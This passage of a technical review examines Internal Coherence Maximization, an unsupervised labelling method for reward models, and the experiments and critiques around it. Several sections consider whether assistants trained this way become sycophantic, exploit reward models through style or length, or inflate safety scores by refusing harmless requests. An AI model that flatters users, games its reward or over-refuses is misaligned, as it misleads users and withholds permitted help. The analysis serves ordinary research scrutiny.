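Shrivastava and colleagues conclude that closing most of this gap on datasets like Alpaca is a minor achievement. Their results make Alpaca a poor dataset for comparing labelling methods, because almost anything that makes the task clear to the model brings its performance close to the ceiling.

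These conditions were favourable because the training sets had roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, every example had a correct answer, and no other feature of the data was more salient than that answer. The same group later built harder datasets that break each of these conditions in turn.

### More data favours golden labels

Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples per dataset, but Alpaca and GSM8K each contain more than ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000, accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points with golden labels. It rose less with the label-free methods, and in most cases not at all. Some of these methods collapsed to 50–55% accuracy after one or two passes through the data.

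The collapse happened when the model kept producing new labels during its own training. Generating all the labels once, before training, prevented it. But with labels from random examples or bootstrapping, training on the larger set still worked no better than training on the smaller one.

Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that a short training run mostly draws out what the model already knows, while a longer one teaches it something new. Labels that come from the model's own judgments can help draw out existing knowledge but are of little use for teaching the model something new. The researchers did not test ICM on the larger sets. It might have done better than the simple methods, but its labels come from the same base model.

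The golden labels used for training on Alpaca are human rankings. ICM had narrowly beaten these human labels at 2,048 pairs, but with enough of them, they pulled ahead of the simple label-free methods. More labels would also teach the model more about the annotators' shared tastes, including any preference for agreement, and that would raise its test score too. The ten-point gain therefore doesn't show how much the model improved at judging quality and how much at imitating the raters.

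### The failed rerun

Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to reproduce ICM. They ran Wen and colleagues' published code on a batch of 256 Alpaca examples, with settings that the original team confirmed it had used for the paper. Label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled the whole batch. On the blog-post task, it peaked at about 65% and gradually fell to about 60%. Other researchers told Shrivastava and colleagues about similar problems.

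Stopping the search at its peak would have given good labels, but a developer without correct labels cannot identify the peak. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore considered it unfair to report the best point of each run.

They did not establish why the labels collapsed. Giving every example the same label would produce an accuracy near 50%, but so could labels that are consistent with one another and wrong about half the time. The accuracy curve alone does not distinguish the two.

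Wen and colleagues thought their results looked too good to be true, so they repeated the experiment on several datasets and ran it from a copy of the data with the labels removed. One of them also replicated the findings independently, with different code and a different base model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. These checks make it unlikely that correct labels had leaked into the search, but they do not explain why the published code failed for another team.

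Mahbub and colleagues had more success, though on different data. Their team included Shi Feng, one of the original ICM researchers. They used the core ICM algorithm with the original settings to label survey answers and other opinions. They ran each search from several random starting points and kept the highest-scoring set of labels. They found one configuration worked across all their benchmarks, but warned that other kinds of data might need different settings.

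Running the algorithm several times and keeping the highest-scoring result could protect against a bad run, and it requires no correct labels. This works only if a failed run scores lower than a good one, and the four-statement example in the previous section showed that this is not guaranteed.

### The cost of the search

The original search is expensive because each step recalculates mutual predictability for every label assigned so far. If a search ends with n labels, the average step takes about n/2 passes through the model, so the total is at least

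n × n/2 = n²/2

Labelling 256 examples takes about 33,000 passes. Labelling 2,048 examples in a single search would take about 2.1 million, or 64 times as many passes for eight times as many labels. A developer could save computing time by splitting the data into separate searches, but the labels in one search would then not be checked against the labels in another.

In June 2025, Wen and colleagues reported that ICM needed an average of 2.0 passes through the model per label when labelling 128 Alpaca examples. Their revised paper gives the same number but calls the unit an iteration, meaning one step of the search. That implies much more compute, because with an average of 64 labels in the set, two steps take at least 128 passes.

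Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours to label 256 examples with Llama 3.1 70B on four high-end H200 chips. Mahbub and colleagues report four to six hours per search. Bootstrapping labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes with up to 128 examples in the prompt, and in only a few minutes with up to 32. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from Shrivastava's group, tested bootstrapping instead of ICM, on the grounds that its labels were about as accurate and took much less compute.

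### A stray space in the prompt

Shrivastava and colleagues found that the original prompts ended with an unnecessary space. Llama models process text in fragments, and a fragment at the start of a word usually includes the space before it. A separate space is therefore unusual in ordinary text, except before numbers. The model continued "The capital of France is" with "Paris", but when the prompt ended with a space, it continued with a distance in kilometres.

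In the actual tasks, this meant the model's most likely next words were mostly numbers, rather than the "True" or "False" the researchers wanted. Removing the space improved accuracy slightly without examples and more with randomly labelled examples.

Shrivastava and colleagues ran their own, simpler methods with corrected prompts, but took ICM's scores from the original paper because their attempts to rerun it had failed. The faulty prompts may have lowered those scores, so ICM might be better than their comparison suggests. The original paper might also overstate ICM's gains over an unaided model, because the faulty prompts affected that baseline too.

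### How the ICM researchers have responded

The comments under Shrivastava and colleagues' post contain no rebuttal from the original team. Wen and colleagues' revised paper does not mention the failed rerun, but it dates from the same month as the post and may have been finished first. The revision adds an author, Fabien Roger, an Anthropic researcher who also co-wrote the post.

Roger had welcomed the method at first. In a comment on the forum post by Wen and colleagues, he described his own variant, which worked on a model's internal activations. It searched for consistent labels that a simple classifier could predict from one another, and it often did about as well as training on correct labels. He later added that follow-up work had made him more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential to ICM's success.

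In that follow-up, Roger's variant performed about as well as CCS on a few datasets. He did not find this surprising in hindsight, because both methods look for a clear separation between true and false statements. The result suggests that some of ICM's 15-point lead over CCS on Alpaca may come from prompting with labelled examples instead of reading a model's activations, so mutual predictability may account for only part of the lead.

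The closest thing to a reply is a theory that Qiu and colleagues published the same month. Its authors include Shi Feng from the ICM team and Tianyi Qiu from the critique. They treat bootstrapping and ICM as two ways of pursuing nearly the same goal, a set of answers that fit together. On this view, bootstrapping should perform well without calculating mutual predictability. They also note that ICM's version of the goal takes more computation.

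Qiu and colleagues' analysis leaves a possible role for a more thorough search. They show that the simplest form of bootstrapping, which generates answers one after another and never revises them, approximates their ideal distribution when answers are drawn at close to the model's ordinary probabilities. The approximation may break down when the aim is to find the most coherent set possible, but a search that revises earlier answers can still work in that case. Alpaca is unlikely to reveal this advantage, because one randomly labelled example already brings the model within a point of its performance with golden examples.

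## The Claude 3.5 Haiku assistant of June 2025

In the first version of their paper, published in June 2025, Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a complete assistant. They trained a reward model on ICM labels, used it to train a chat assistant, and compared this assistant with one trained the same way on human labels. They were motivated partly by a worry that RLHF might train models to "tell us what we want to hear even if it's wrong". Both the reward model and the assistant did better with ICM labels than with human labels, but on measures that provide little evidence about that worry.

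### From 6,000 labels to nearly 400,000

The experiment used nearly 400,000 pairs of answers from the production preference data for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small, fast model that Anthropic announced in October 2024. Wen and colleagues trained a comparison reward model on the existing human labels and another on new labels they made without using the human ones.

Labelling all 400,000 pairs with ICM would have taken far too much compute. By the n²/2 estimate, a single search would need at least 80 billion passes through the model, compared with 18 million for 6,000 pairs. The researchers therefore ran ICM on only 6,000 pairs and used those labels to train a first reward model, built on Claude 3 Haiku. That model labelled the remaining 98.5% of the pairs, and the researchers trained the final reward model on the whole set.

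This second step can remove random errors. Suppose ICM labels pairs of one working and one buggy program, and picks the working one 75% of the time, with random mistakes. A reward model fits these labels best by scoring working programs ln(3), or about 1.1 points, higher than buggy ones. If it then labels new pairs by choosing the higher-scoring answer, it will pick the working program every time, so its labels will be more accurate than the ones it was trained on.

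The same process makes a shared bias more visible. In the earlier example, labels favoured a soothing answer over an equally good one by 53 to 47, so the reward model learned to score the soothing answer 0.12 points higher. If that model then labels new pairs by the higher score, the soothing answer will win every time the two are otherwise equal. A gap that small will rarely matter when one answer is clearly better, so the damage depends on how many close calls the data contain.

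Mistakes about a particular topic can spread too. If the topic makes up 1% of the data, ICM will label about 60 pairs on it. If most of those labels are wrong for the same reason, the first reward model could repeat the mistake on nearly 4,000 pairs, and the final reward model would be trained on few labels that contradict it.

Labels chosen by the higher score are also more uniform than people's choices, which could make the final reward model overconfident. In the comments on Wen and colleagues' forum post, one reader worried that an assistant might exploit unjustifiably high scores. Another replied that multiplying all the scores by a constant should not cause such exploitation, and that the bigger danger is a reward model that scores very bad answers above very good ones. The formula for the ideal assistant supports the reply, because it depends on β × r. Doubling every score therefore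 has the same effect as doubling β, and a developer can halve β to compensate. But changing β, which sets the strength of optimisation, will not correct a reward model that scores flattery above accuracy.

### A small lead on RewardBench

The reward model trained on ICM labels scored 75.0% on RewardBench, compared with 72.2% for the one trained on human labels. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark, which has a core set of 2,985 pairs in four sections.

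| Section | Pairs | What the reward model should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | A thorough, correct answer over a weaker one |
| Chat Hard | 456 | An answer to the actual request over one that looks good but misses the point |
| Safety | 740 | Refusing dangerous requests, but answering harmless ones that merely sound dangerous |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Correct mathematics or code over a flawed version |

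One advantage of RewardBench over the Alpaca test is that nearly half its pairs depend on whether a solution or program is correct, regardless of raters' shared tastes. By contrast, Lambert and colleagues put the highest achievable accuracy on older human-preference test sets, including hh-rlhf, at 60–70%, because annotators disagree so often.

This difference may help explain an apparent conflict with the Alpaca results. Shrivastava and colleagues found that human labels beat simple label-free methods with about 30,000 training examples. Here the ICM-labelled reward model scored higher, even though the production dataset was more than ten times larger. More human labels help a model predict people's choices, which is what Alpaca tests, whereas RewardBench more often tests whether the model can recognise a correct answer. This is only a possible explanation, because the two experiments also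 used different models and labelling methods.

With 2,985 pairs, the difference between two scores near 74% has a standard error of roughly 1.1 to 1.3 points, depending on how one averages the sections. The 2.8-point lead is a little over twice that, so the choice of test pairs probably does not explain all of it. But this leaves out variation between training runs. ICM starts from random labels, and other researchers have seen its searches collapse, so another run could have produced a better or worse reward model. Wen and colleagues give no error bars for the two scores.

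Neither score was high for its time. ArmoRM, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 90.8% across the same four sections in Lambert and colleagues' 2024 results. The human labels came from Anthropic's production data, but the reward model trained on them was a fairly weak baseline on this benchmark.

No section is devoted to sycophancy. A reward model could detect buggy code and dangerous requests and still give the higher score to an answer that endorses a user's false belief.

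### Training the two assistants

Both assistants started from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model and went through 20,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, each an attempt at one prompt. The assistant trained on ICM labels won 60% of head-to-head comparisons with the one trained on human labels.

This training run was short compared with the 250,000 episodes per assistant that the same team later used with Claude 4 Sonnet. If an assistant learns faster from one reward model than from another, a short run can make the first reward model look better even if longer training would produce equally good assistants from both.

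Wen and colleagues built the reward model on Claude 3 Haiku but trained the assistant from the newer Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that such mismatches can matter a great deal. They trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model fine-tuned on example answers, against 17 reward models. Some had been developed from Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but was trained differently afterwards. Even this difference made the resulting assistants much worse, including when the reward model scored very well on the paper's benchmark. Performance also suffered when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in reinforcement learning.

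The Haiku mismatch may have weakened both assistants. If it weakened them equally, the comparison is still fair, but both could have been better without it. It could also have weakened one more than the other, and we can't tell from the experiment which.

Malik and colleagues' results also make it harder to attribute the ICM-labelled assistant's 60% win rate to its reward model's lead on RewardBench. When the reward models matched the assistant well, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the newer, harder benchmark produced similarly good assistants. Benchmark scores were much better at predicting how well a reward model could pick the best of 16 finished answers. A 2.8-point lead is therefore a weak reason to expect a better assistant after reinforcement learning.

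Wen and colleagues do not state how many comparisons they made or give error bars for the 60% win rate, so the size of the margin is uncertain. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 50% to 70% with 100 comparisons, and from 57% to 63% with 1,000. Neither interval would account for chance differences between training runs, which the researchers could measure only by training several assistants of each kind.

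### How much better is a 60% win rate?

Wen and colleagues also tested the released version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which won 92% of its comparisons with the same human-labelled baseline. To compare the two margins, it helps to convert them to Elo points, the scale that chess organisations use to rate players. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) describes using this scale in earlier evaluations of its models, with a 64% win rate corresponding to a 100-point lead. The conversion is:

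Elo lead = 400 × log₁₀(win rate / (1 − win rate))

| Assistant | Win rate against the human-labelled baseline | Elo lead over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| ICM-labelled | 60% | about 70 |
| Released Claude 3.5 Haiku | 92% | about 424 |

The released model is therefore about 354 points ahead of the ICM-labelled assistant, which implies that it would win about 88% of comparisons between them:

1 / (1 + 10^(−354/400)) ≈ 0.88

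The 88% estimate is inferred from two win rates rather than measured in a direct comparison, and it relies on the Bradley-Terry assumption that a single number can represent each assistant's strength. Without that assumption, the win rates support a much weaker conclusion. Suppose each assistant gives one answer per prompt. The released model beats the baseline on 92% of prompts, and the baseline beats the ICM-labelled assistant on 40%. Both must happen on at least 32% of prompts, and on those the released model is certain to beat the ICM-labelled assistant. Either could win on the rest, though a result as low as 32% would require a very odd pattern of strengths and weaknesses.

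On the Elo scale, switching to ICM labels closed about a sixth of the gap between the human-labelled baseline and the released model. Both the baseline and the released model learned from human preferences, so most of the gap must come from other parts of their training. Anthropic says its methods for the Claude 3 family included Constitutional AI, in which written principles guide training. ICM beat a limited training run on human labels, which is much easier to beat than the best assistant Anthropic could build with them.

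The 92% figure may exaggerate the difference in quality. Anthropic may have trained the released model against a reward model similar to the one used to judge the comparison, in which case the released model had already learned to write responses that such a reward model scores highly.

The Decoder's early article *Anthropic researchers teach language models to fine-tune themselves* reported the 60% win rate but left out the released model's 92% and the identity of the judge. It also suggested that ICM might align models without passing on human flaws such as bias.

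### A judge that may share the raters' tastes

The judge was the reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger assistant. Anthropic released two versions under that name, in June and October 2024, and Wen and colleagues do not say which one they mean.

Anthropic has published little about this reward model's training data, but its general account of the Claude 3 family offers some clues. Anthropic paid workers to choose the outputs they preferred, and used some of this work to train its models. It combined human feedback with Constitutional AI, so the reward model may have been trained on both people's choices and judgements based on written principles. Anthropic also says that some of the human feedback used to fine-tune Claude was released publicly alongside its RLHF research. That description fits hh-rlhf, where Sharma and colleagues found that workers favoured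 answers matching the user's beliefs. These general statements do not establish which data was used to train the reward model that judged the contest.

Such a judge arguably makes ICM's win more impressive. The human-labelled assistant learned from Anthropic's production labels, and the judge probably learned from similar ones. If the two shared biases, the human-labelled assistant should have had an advantage, but it lost.

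That argument works only if the human-labelled assistant learned the raters' biases more strongly than the ICM-labelled one. The ICM-labelled assistant could have learned a similar bias from its base model's predictions and ended up even more agreeable. Suppose, for illustration, that users are mistaken in 20% of the test prompts and that the assistants are equally good on the rest. If the judge prefers agreement and the ICM-labelled assistant always agrees more with mistaken users, it will win all of that 20% and half of the other 80%, or 60% overall. It will also win 60% if the judge prefers accuracy and it always corrects those users better, so the win rate alone cannot show whether it is more flattering or more truthful.

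A judge could realistically prefer agreement, since Sharma and colleagues found that the reward model behind Claude 2 sometimes scored endorsements of misconceptions above corrections. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's reward model was newer and may have been better, but the contest did not test it for this weakness.

Style creates a similar problem. Lambert and colleagues cite research that found a strong correlation between the length of an answer and its reward score. *RM-Bench* (2024) compared assistants from the Tulu 2.5 series, trained with the same reinforcement learning data and settings but different reward models. Assistants trained with reward models that put substance above style depended less on style for their performance. The paper measured this by comparing each assistant's results on ordinary evaluations with its results on style-controlled ones. In a contest without such a control, a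 reward model that favours a certain style would score that style as quality.

Human judges would not have entirely solved the problem, since they may share the tastes of the people who made the training labels. But Anthropic did use human raters to evaluate the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, and some of their tests came closer to measuring honesty. In one, workers tried to get the models to make false statements, and the more honest answer won. Claude 3.5 Haiku won 42% of these comparisons against the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% of the coding comparisons, according to Anthropic's *Model Card Addendum*. Separate results like these can show whether an assistant improved in one respect and got worse in another.

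Wen and colleagues do not report measuring sycophancy in either of their assistants. They could have tested for it without a reward model as judge, by asking factual questions with known answers, challenging the assistants' correct answers, and counting how often each assistant backed down. Such a test should include a case that a commenter described on their forum post, in which a model knows what people want to hear but believes something else to be true.

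## The Claude 4 Sonnet assistant and its reward models

In January 2026, Wen and colleagues revised their paper and replaced the Haiku assistant with one built on Claude 4 Sonnet, a newer and more capable Anthropic model. In the abstract of 11 June 2025, they had written that both the reward model and the assistant "outperform their human-supervised counterparts". In the revised abstract, they claim only that the ICM-labelled assistant matches the human-labelled one on average, with higher scores on chat and safety and lower scores on mathematics and coding. They no longer compare the two reward models in the abstract, but they report in an appendix that the human-labelled one built on Sonnet performs better.

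The new experiment used 5,000 pairs of answers instead of nearly 400,000. ICM labelled all of them, so the researchers did not need an intermediate reward model to label any. They built the reward models and the assistants on the same base model, which corrects what Wen and colleagues had called an oversight in the Haiku experiment. For comparison, they trained reward models on human labels of "production-grade" quality for the same pairs. But 5,000 labels is a small number by Anthropic's standards, so matching them does not show that ICM could match everything a company's raters can supply.

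### Folds instead of one long prompt

The original search has to fit many labelled examples into one prompt, but a single production example can run to thousands of tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. The search was also slow, since it labelled one example at a time. For the Sonnet experiment, the researchers developed scalable ICM, a variant that fine-tunes the model on the labels instead of listing them in a prompt:

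1. The base model labels every claim without seeing any examples, and a consistency rule removes the contradictions.
2. The algorithm divides the claims at random into groups called folds.
3. For each fold, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels in all the other folds. The copy then relabels the fold left out of its training.
4. The consistency rule removes contradictions among the new labels.
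5. The algorithm merges the folds, fine-tunes the main model on all the new labels, and returns to step 2 for another round.

Step 3 replaces mutual predictability. To measure exactly how well each label follows from all the others, the researchers would have to fine-tune a separate model for every label. With ten folds, they need only ten models for 5,000 pairs, each trained on 4,500 of them. They keep a label in that round if a model trained on the other folds predicts it too.

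Opposite claims about the same pair always go into the same fold. Otherwise, a copy trained on the label "true" for "A is better than B" could easily predict "false" for "B is better than A", so the two labels would seem to support each other even if both were wrong.

The consistency rule keeps the claim the model is most confident about and changes the opposite claim to fit. If the model gives "A is better than B" an 80% chance of being true and the reverse a 70% chance, the first stays true and the second becomes false. The original search compared the total score of each consistent option, but doing so now would require a separate fine-tuning run for every option.

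All the fine-tuning runs in a round can happen at the same time. The appendix gives the number of runs as the dataset size divided by the number of folds, which would be 500 in this example, but the pseudocode trains only one model per fold. By the n²/2 estimate, the original search would need at least 12.5 million passes through the model to label 5,000 pairs, and each pass would use a prompt far too long for the model to process.

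Scalable ICM has no overall score to maximise, no temperature, and no step that rejects changes for the worse. It more closely resembles the bootstrapping that Shrivastava and colleagues found nearly as good as golden labels. The Sonnet experiment is therefore evidence for repeated relabelling with a consistency rule, but little evidence for the original search. Roger had described a similar use of folds, for his variant that works on a model's activations, in the comments on Wen and colleagues' forum post.

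If the researchers ran the pseudocode as written, the check becomes weaker after the first round. Each round ends by fine-tuning the main model on every label, and the next round's copies start from that model. Each copy has therefore already trained on the labels it is about to replace and may partly reproduce them from memory. Starting each copy from the original base model would avoid this. The choice of starting model could matter on larger datasets, because Shrivastava and colleagues saw accuracy collapse in some runs where a model kept relabelling data during its own training.

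### Starting from unaided guesses

Step 1 labels the whole dataset at the start. Wen and colleagues warned against this in June 2025, after finding that it often trapped the search. They do not explain why scalable ICM should avoid this problem.

One possible reason is that the original search changes only a label or two at a time. When many labels share a mistake, correcting one makes that label harder to predict from the rest, so the search tends to reject the correction. Scalable ICM can relabel the entire dataset in one round, and it accepts every change.

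Fine-tuning can also average out random mistakes, as the first reward model could in the Haiku experiment. If the model's unaided guesses are right for 55% of 4,500 pairs, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 450. That may be enough for a copy of the model fine-tuned on these labels to learn what the correct ones have in common.

It could also strengthen a bias in the unaided guesses. Holding out a fold would not reveal the problem, because every fold would contain the same bias.

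Later work raises doubts about how much information Sonnet's unaided guesses contain. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents invent ways to train a strong model using a weaker model's labels. In one method, the strong base model chooses between two answers under several wordings and in both orders, and the strength of its preference helps estimate which of the weaker model's labels are wrong. With small models, this method closed 78% of the gap between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct labels.

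On chat-helpfulness data with Claude 4 Sonnet, the method improved the result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The base model's preferences between production answers were too weak to correct the labels. The researchers suspect they asked for its judgment in the wrong way, since they only had it pick A or B in a single token. Scalable ICM also begins by asking the base model for judgments without examples. If its first labels were similarly weak, most of the improvement must have come from later rounds, but Wen and colleagues do not report accuracy for each round.

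The same project directly tested a simpler form of unsupervised elicitation, based on the model's unaided judgments. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning this and three other existing methods on chat preferences, and the best of the four closed 23% of the gap. However, the strong model in that test had 4 billion parameters, and methods that draw out a model's existing knowledge should work better on models that know more.

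### Better models helped more than ten times the data

To see how ICM scales, Wen and colleagues trained eight reward models, one for each combination of Claude model (3.5 Haiku or 4 Sonnet), number of pairs (512 or 5,000), and label source (ICM or human). The table gives each reward model's average accuracy on RewardBench, where guessing would get 0.50.

| Labels and base model | 512 pairs | 5,000 pairs |
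|---|---|---|
| ICM, Haiku | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Human, Haiku | about 0.54–0.60 | slightly below 0.69 |
| ICM, Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Human, Sonnet | about 0.73–0.75 | above 0.79 |

Switching from Haiku to Sonnet raised ICM's accuracy by 10 or 11 points, while using about ten times as many pairs raised it by 5 or 6. Sonnet with 512 ICM-labelled pairs scored higher than Haiku with 5,000. This fits the theory that ICM draws out knowledge already in the base model.

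The ranges for 512 human labels are estimates based on a comparison in the appendix. Wen and colleagues report that ICM with 5,000 pairs beat 512 human labels by 15.2% on Haiku and 6% on Sonnet. They do not make clear whether these are percentage points or relative increases, so the ranges cover both.

That comparison gave ICM about ten times as many pairs. Wen and colleagues justify this by noting that unlabelled pairs are plentiful, while expert labels for difficult tasks may be too expensive to collect in large numbers. A developer with a fixed labelling budget might have to choose between a few expert labels and many unlabelled pairs. But when both methods had 512 pairs, ICM led by roughly 3 to 9 points on Haiku and was about even on Sonnet. With 5,000 pairs each, ICM was slightly ahead on Haiku and behind on Sonnet.

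So ICM's advantage over human labels shrank as the base model improved. The stronger model evidently benefited more from good human labels as well as from its own. This trend is the opposite of what Wen and colleagues expect once models have broad superhuman abilities. They predict that ICM will then overtake human labels, because people would make poor teachers. The results do not contradict this prediction, since people can still judge most RewardBench questions well.

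### Where human labels made the difference

Most of the reward models did little better than guessing on two test sets, Chat-hard and Math-debiased. The exception was Sonnet trained on 5,000 human labels, which reached 0.66.

Chat Hard is difficult because it offers few superficial clues about which answer is better. Lambert and colleagues explain that many of its pairs contain two answers in a similar style, one of which addresses a slightly different question. Some otherwise good reward models score poorly on it. Starling-RM-34B, for example, scored 96.9% on ordinary chat pairs but only 57.2% on Chat Hard.

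The name "Math-debiased" suggests a version of RewardBench's mathematics pairs with a similar clue removed. In the original pairs, the correct solution is a reference answer and the incorrect one comes from a language model. A reward model could therefore pick the right solution by its style, without checking the mathematics.

On these two sets, human labels seem to have taught Sonnet to ignore an answer's style, at least some of the time. Wen and colleagues are not surprised that ICM fell behind, since it cannot draw out an ability that the base model lacks. But Sonnet may have had the ability without using it to label the pairs. A model that can check a proof may still judge more easily whether an answer looks helpful, and the search would keep labels based on that judgment if each could be predicted from the others.

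Wen and colleagues say that the production data was not part of Sonnet's pretraining text, so the difference does not come from Sonnet having already seen the human labels.

### An even result between the assistants

The researchers then trained one assistant against the ICM-labelled Sonnet reward model and one against its human-labelled counterpart. Each assistant trained for 250,000 episodes on a mix of mathematics, coding and instruction-following tasks.

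The researchers compared the assistants using only the prompts from RewardBench. Each assistant wrote its own answers, and the production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, another Anthropic model, scored them. As in the Haiku contest, the reward model may have favoured the same kinds of answers as the people who labelled the training data. The mathematics and coding scores are also ratings from this reward model, not the proportion of answers that were correct.

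The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained on ICM labels did better than the one trained on human labels on chat and safety, but worse on mathematics and code. Wen and colleagues suspect that the human labels were of higher quality in those last two areas, where answers are clearly right or wrong. This fits the reward models' results on the debiased mathematics set.

The two assistants can be even on average and still differ in ways that matter to users. A company whose customers mostly write software would have good reason to prefer the human-labelled assistant. A higher safety score could reflect better judgment or simply more refusals, depending on what the Opus reward model favours. Lambert and colleagues found that some reward models favour refusals even when the request is harmless. One model chose correctly on 80.5% of the prompts in one set that called for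 a refusal, but on only 41.6% of those that called for an answer.

Wen and colleagues do not report a sycophancy test for either assistant. The scores could mean that the ICM-labelled assistant is more sycophantic, since a more agreeable assistant could earn higher scores from the judge in conversation without getting better at mathematics or code. They are equally compatible with an assistant that is better at conversation and no more agreeable. Distinguishing between these explanations would require testing both assistants on prompts in which the user is wrong.

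### How a less accurate reward model can train an equal assistant

The ICM-labelled reward model was less accurate on average, yet its assistant kept up. Other experiments suggest that this is not unusual.

Both Sonnet reward models may already have been good enough that the gap between them had little effect. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, well-matched reward models of quite different accuracy all raised an open assistant's average score on nine tasks from 54.1 to about 60.

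Accuracy also doesn't measure why a reward model prefers the better answer. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out reasons for their choices. Their accuracy on HelpSteer3, a preference benchmark, had a correlation of 0.366 with the performance of the assistants trained against them. A stricter measure that also assessed the quality of the reasoning had a correlation of 0.947. The weak correlation for accuracy is partly to be expected, because the reward models' accuracies all fell between 73% and 76%. Still, two reward models can choose the same answers for different reasons, and assistants trained against them may learn different things.

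Benchmarks also test a reward model on other models' answers, whereas reinforcement learning uses it to score the assistant's own. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang et al., 2025) compared reward models on both kinds. One was trained only on pairs of answers written by the assistant it would later be used to train. It ranked 66% of that assistant's pairs correctly, and 63% of pairs from a standard dataset. Another, trained only on the standard dataset, ranked 59% of the assistant's pairs correctly and 76% of the dataset's. The second would look much better on a benchmark, even though the first was better at scoring the assistant's answers.

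Both Sonnet reward models learned from the same pairs, so they did not differ in this way. But the human-labelled model's lead on RewardBench might have been smaller, or absent, on the answers the assistants wrote during training. Its lead on Chat Hard did not put its assistant ahead, since the ICM-labelled assistant learned about 2.5 times as fast on both Chat and Chat Hard.

### Why training might have gone faster

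Learning 2.5 times as fast, the ICM-labelled assistant would need 100,000 episodes to reach a score that took the human-labelled one 250,000. The ICM-labelled Haiku assistant had a much shorter training run, so some of its 60% win rate might reflect faster learning rather than a better final result.

Wen and colleagues call the difference in speed interesting but do not explain it. One possible explanation is that the reward model trained on ICM's labels rewards answers based on distinctions the assistant can already make. Those labels came from the same base model that the assistant started from, so the assistant might only need to apply its existing idea of a helpful answer more consistently. Human labels may reflect distinctions that the assistant would first have to learn. The earlier finding that ICM's labels work better in a prompt than randomly corrupted labels of equal accuracy supports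 this explanation only indirectly.

A less encouraging explanation is that the reward is easier to increase. If the ICM-labelled reward model relies more on tone, length or agreement, the assistant could raise its score quickly by changing its style. Correcting a user's mistake or answering a trick question takes more skill, so a reward for doing these would rise more slowly.

The work of Razin and colleagues helps to explain how either could speed up training. They focus on reward variance, a measure of how widely a reward model's scores differ between the answers an assistant is likely to write. If all those answers get nearly the same score, the assistant has little indication of which way to change, even when the reward model ranks them perfectly. The researchers prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

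(average reward variance)^(−1/3)

with other factors held constant. If training times followed this formula exactly, learning 2.5 times as fast would require about 16 times the variance, because 2.5³ is 15.6. The formula gives only a minimum time, however, so a smaller difference could be enough in practice.

Razin and colleagues also tested the idea on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. They treated one reward model's scores as the truth, then compressed those scores into a narrower range without changing their ranking. The resulting reward model was perfectly accurate, but the assistant improved more slowly with it than with reward models that were right only about two-thirds of the time. Across their reward models, the variance of the scores correlated at 0.83 with the true improvement after one pass through the training prompts, while accuracy on the assistant's own answers correlated at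 −0.28. The negative correlation is partly due to including the model with compressed scores.

A reward model trained on ICM labels could plausibly produce a wider spread of scores than one trained on human labels. ICM searches for labels that the base model can predict, so a reward model trained on them should fit them with confidence. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if a reward model gives one kind of answer a 90% chance of beating another, their scores differ by 2.2 points. If human labels are more mixed and the probability is 73%, the difference is only 1 point. The first gap gives nearly five times the variance of the second. The larger gap would also have a stronger effect on the assistant's training at the same β, unless the researchers put both sets of scores on a common scale. Any faster learning might then be due entirely to the size of the score differences, rather than to which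 answers each reward model scores higher.

A reward with high variance is not necessarily a good one. Among the public reward models that Razin and colleagues tested, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance and its own scores rose the most in training, but the true reward did not rise to match because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. In the Sonnet experiment, a separate Opus reward model scored the assistant's faster progress, which makes it less likely that the assistant was only exploiting the reward model it was trained with. But the Opus reward model might also give high scores to the same superficial features.

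The reported results do not settle which explanation is right. Longer training could help distinguish them, because Razin and colleagues found that an inaccurate reward model can speed up early progress but cause the true reward to level off sooner or even fall. Measuring how far each assistant had drifted from its starting point when it reached a given score could also help. In their experiments, assistants trained with more accurate reward models usually drifted less to achieve the same true reward. If the ICM-labelled reward model matched the assistant's own concept of quality, its assistant should reach a good score with relatively little drift. Both tests would need a measure of quality that does not depend on a reward model with similar preferences.

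### Adding a written constitution

The task description in the Sonnet experiment was a single sentence, "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". It doesn't define these qualities or rank them, so the labels depend on how the base model interprets them and weighs them when they conflict. For example, a user who wants reassurance may find an honest correction less helpful.

In both versions of the paper, Wen and colleagues propose giving people more control by pairing ICM with a written constitution. ICM would label which answers follow the constitution more closely, and developers would then train a reward model and an assistant as before. Wen and colleagues suggest checking the model's understanding of the constitution with scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise AI systems on tasks they find hard to judge unaided.

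The revised paper's ethics statement cites the Sonnet experiment as empirical support for combining ICM with a constitution. The experiment shows that the procedure can produce a working assistant from a one-sentence description, but it does not test whether ICM can follow a longer document or a principle that conflicts with the judgments the base model would otherwise make.

A principle against sycophancy would be a useful test. Developers could ask which answer better corrects a user's false belief, run ICM on pairs where they know the user is wrong, and compare the labels with the facts. If the base model tends to treat "better" as "more agreeable", the explicit wording might change that. It might also fail, since Canavan and colleagues found that similar methods often follow the most salient feature of the data even when the prompt specifies another.

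A constitution would also bring some human judgment back into the process. Its writers would decide which principles to include and how to resolve conflicts between them, and the people checking the labels could share the biases of the raters they replaced. But they would make far fewer decisions than raters do, and others could challenge those decisions using a written standard.

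## Moral and cultural judgements: whose values the labels reproduce

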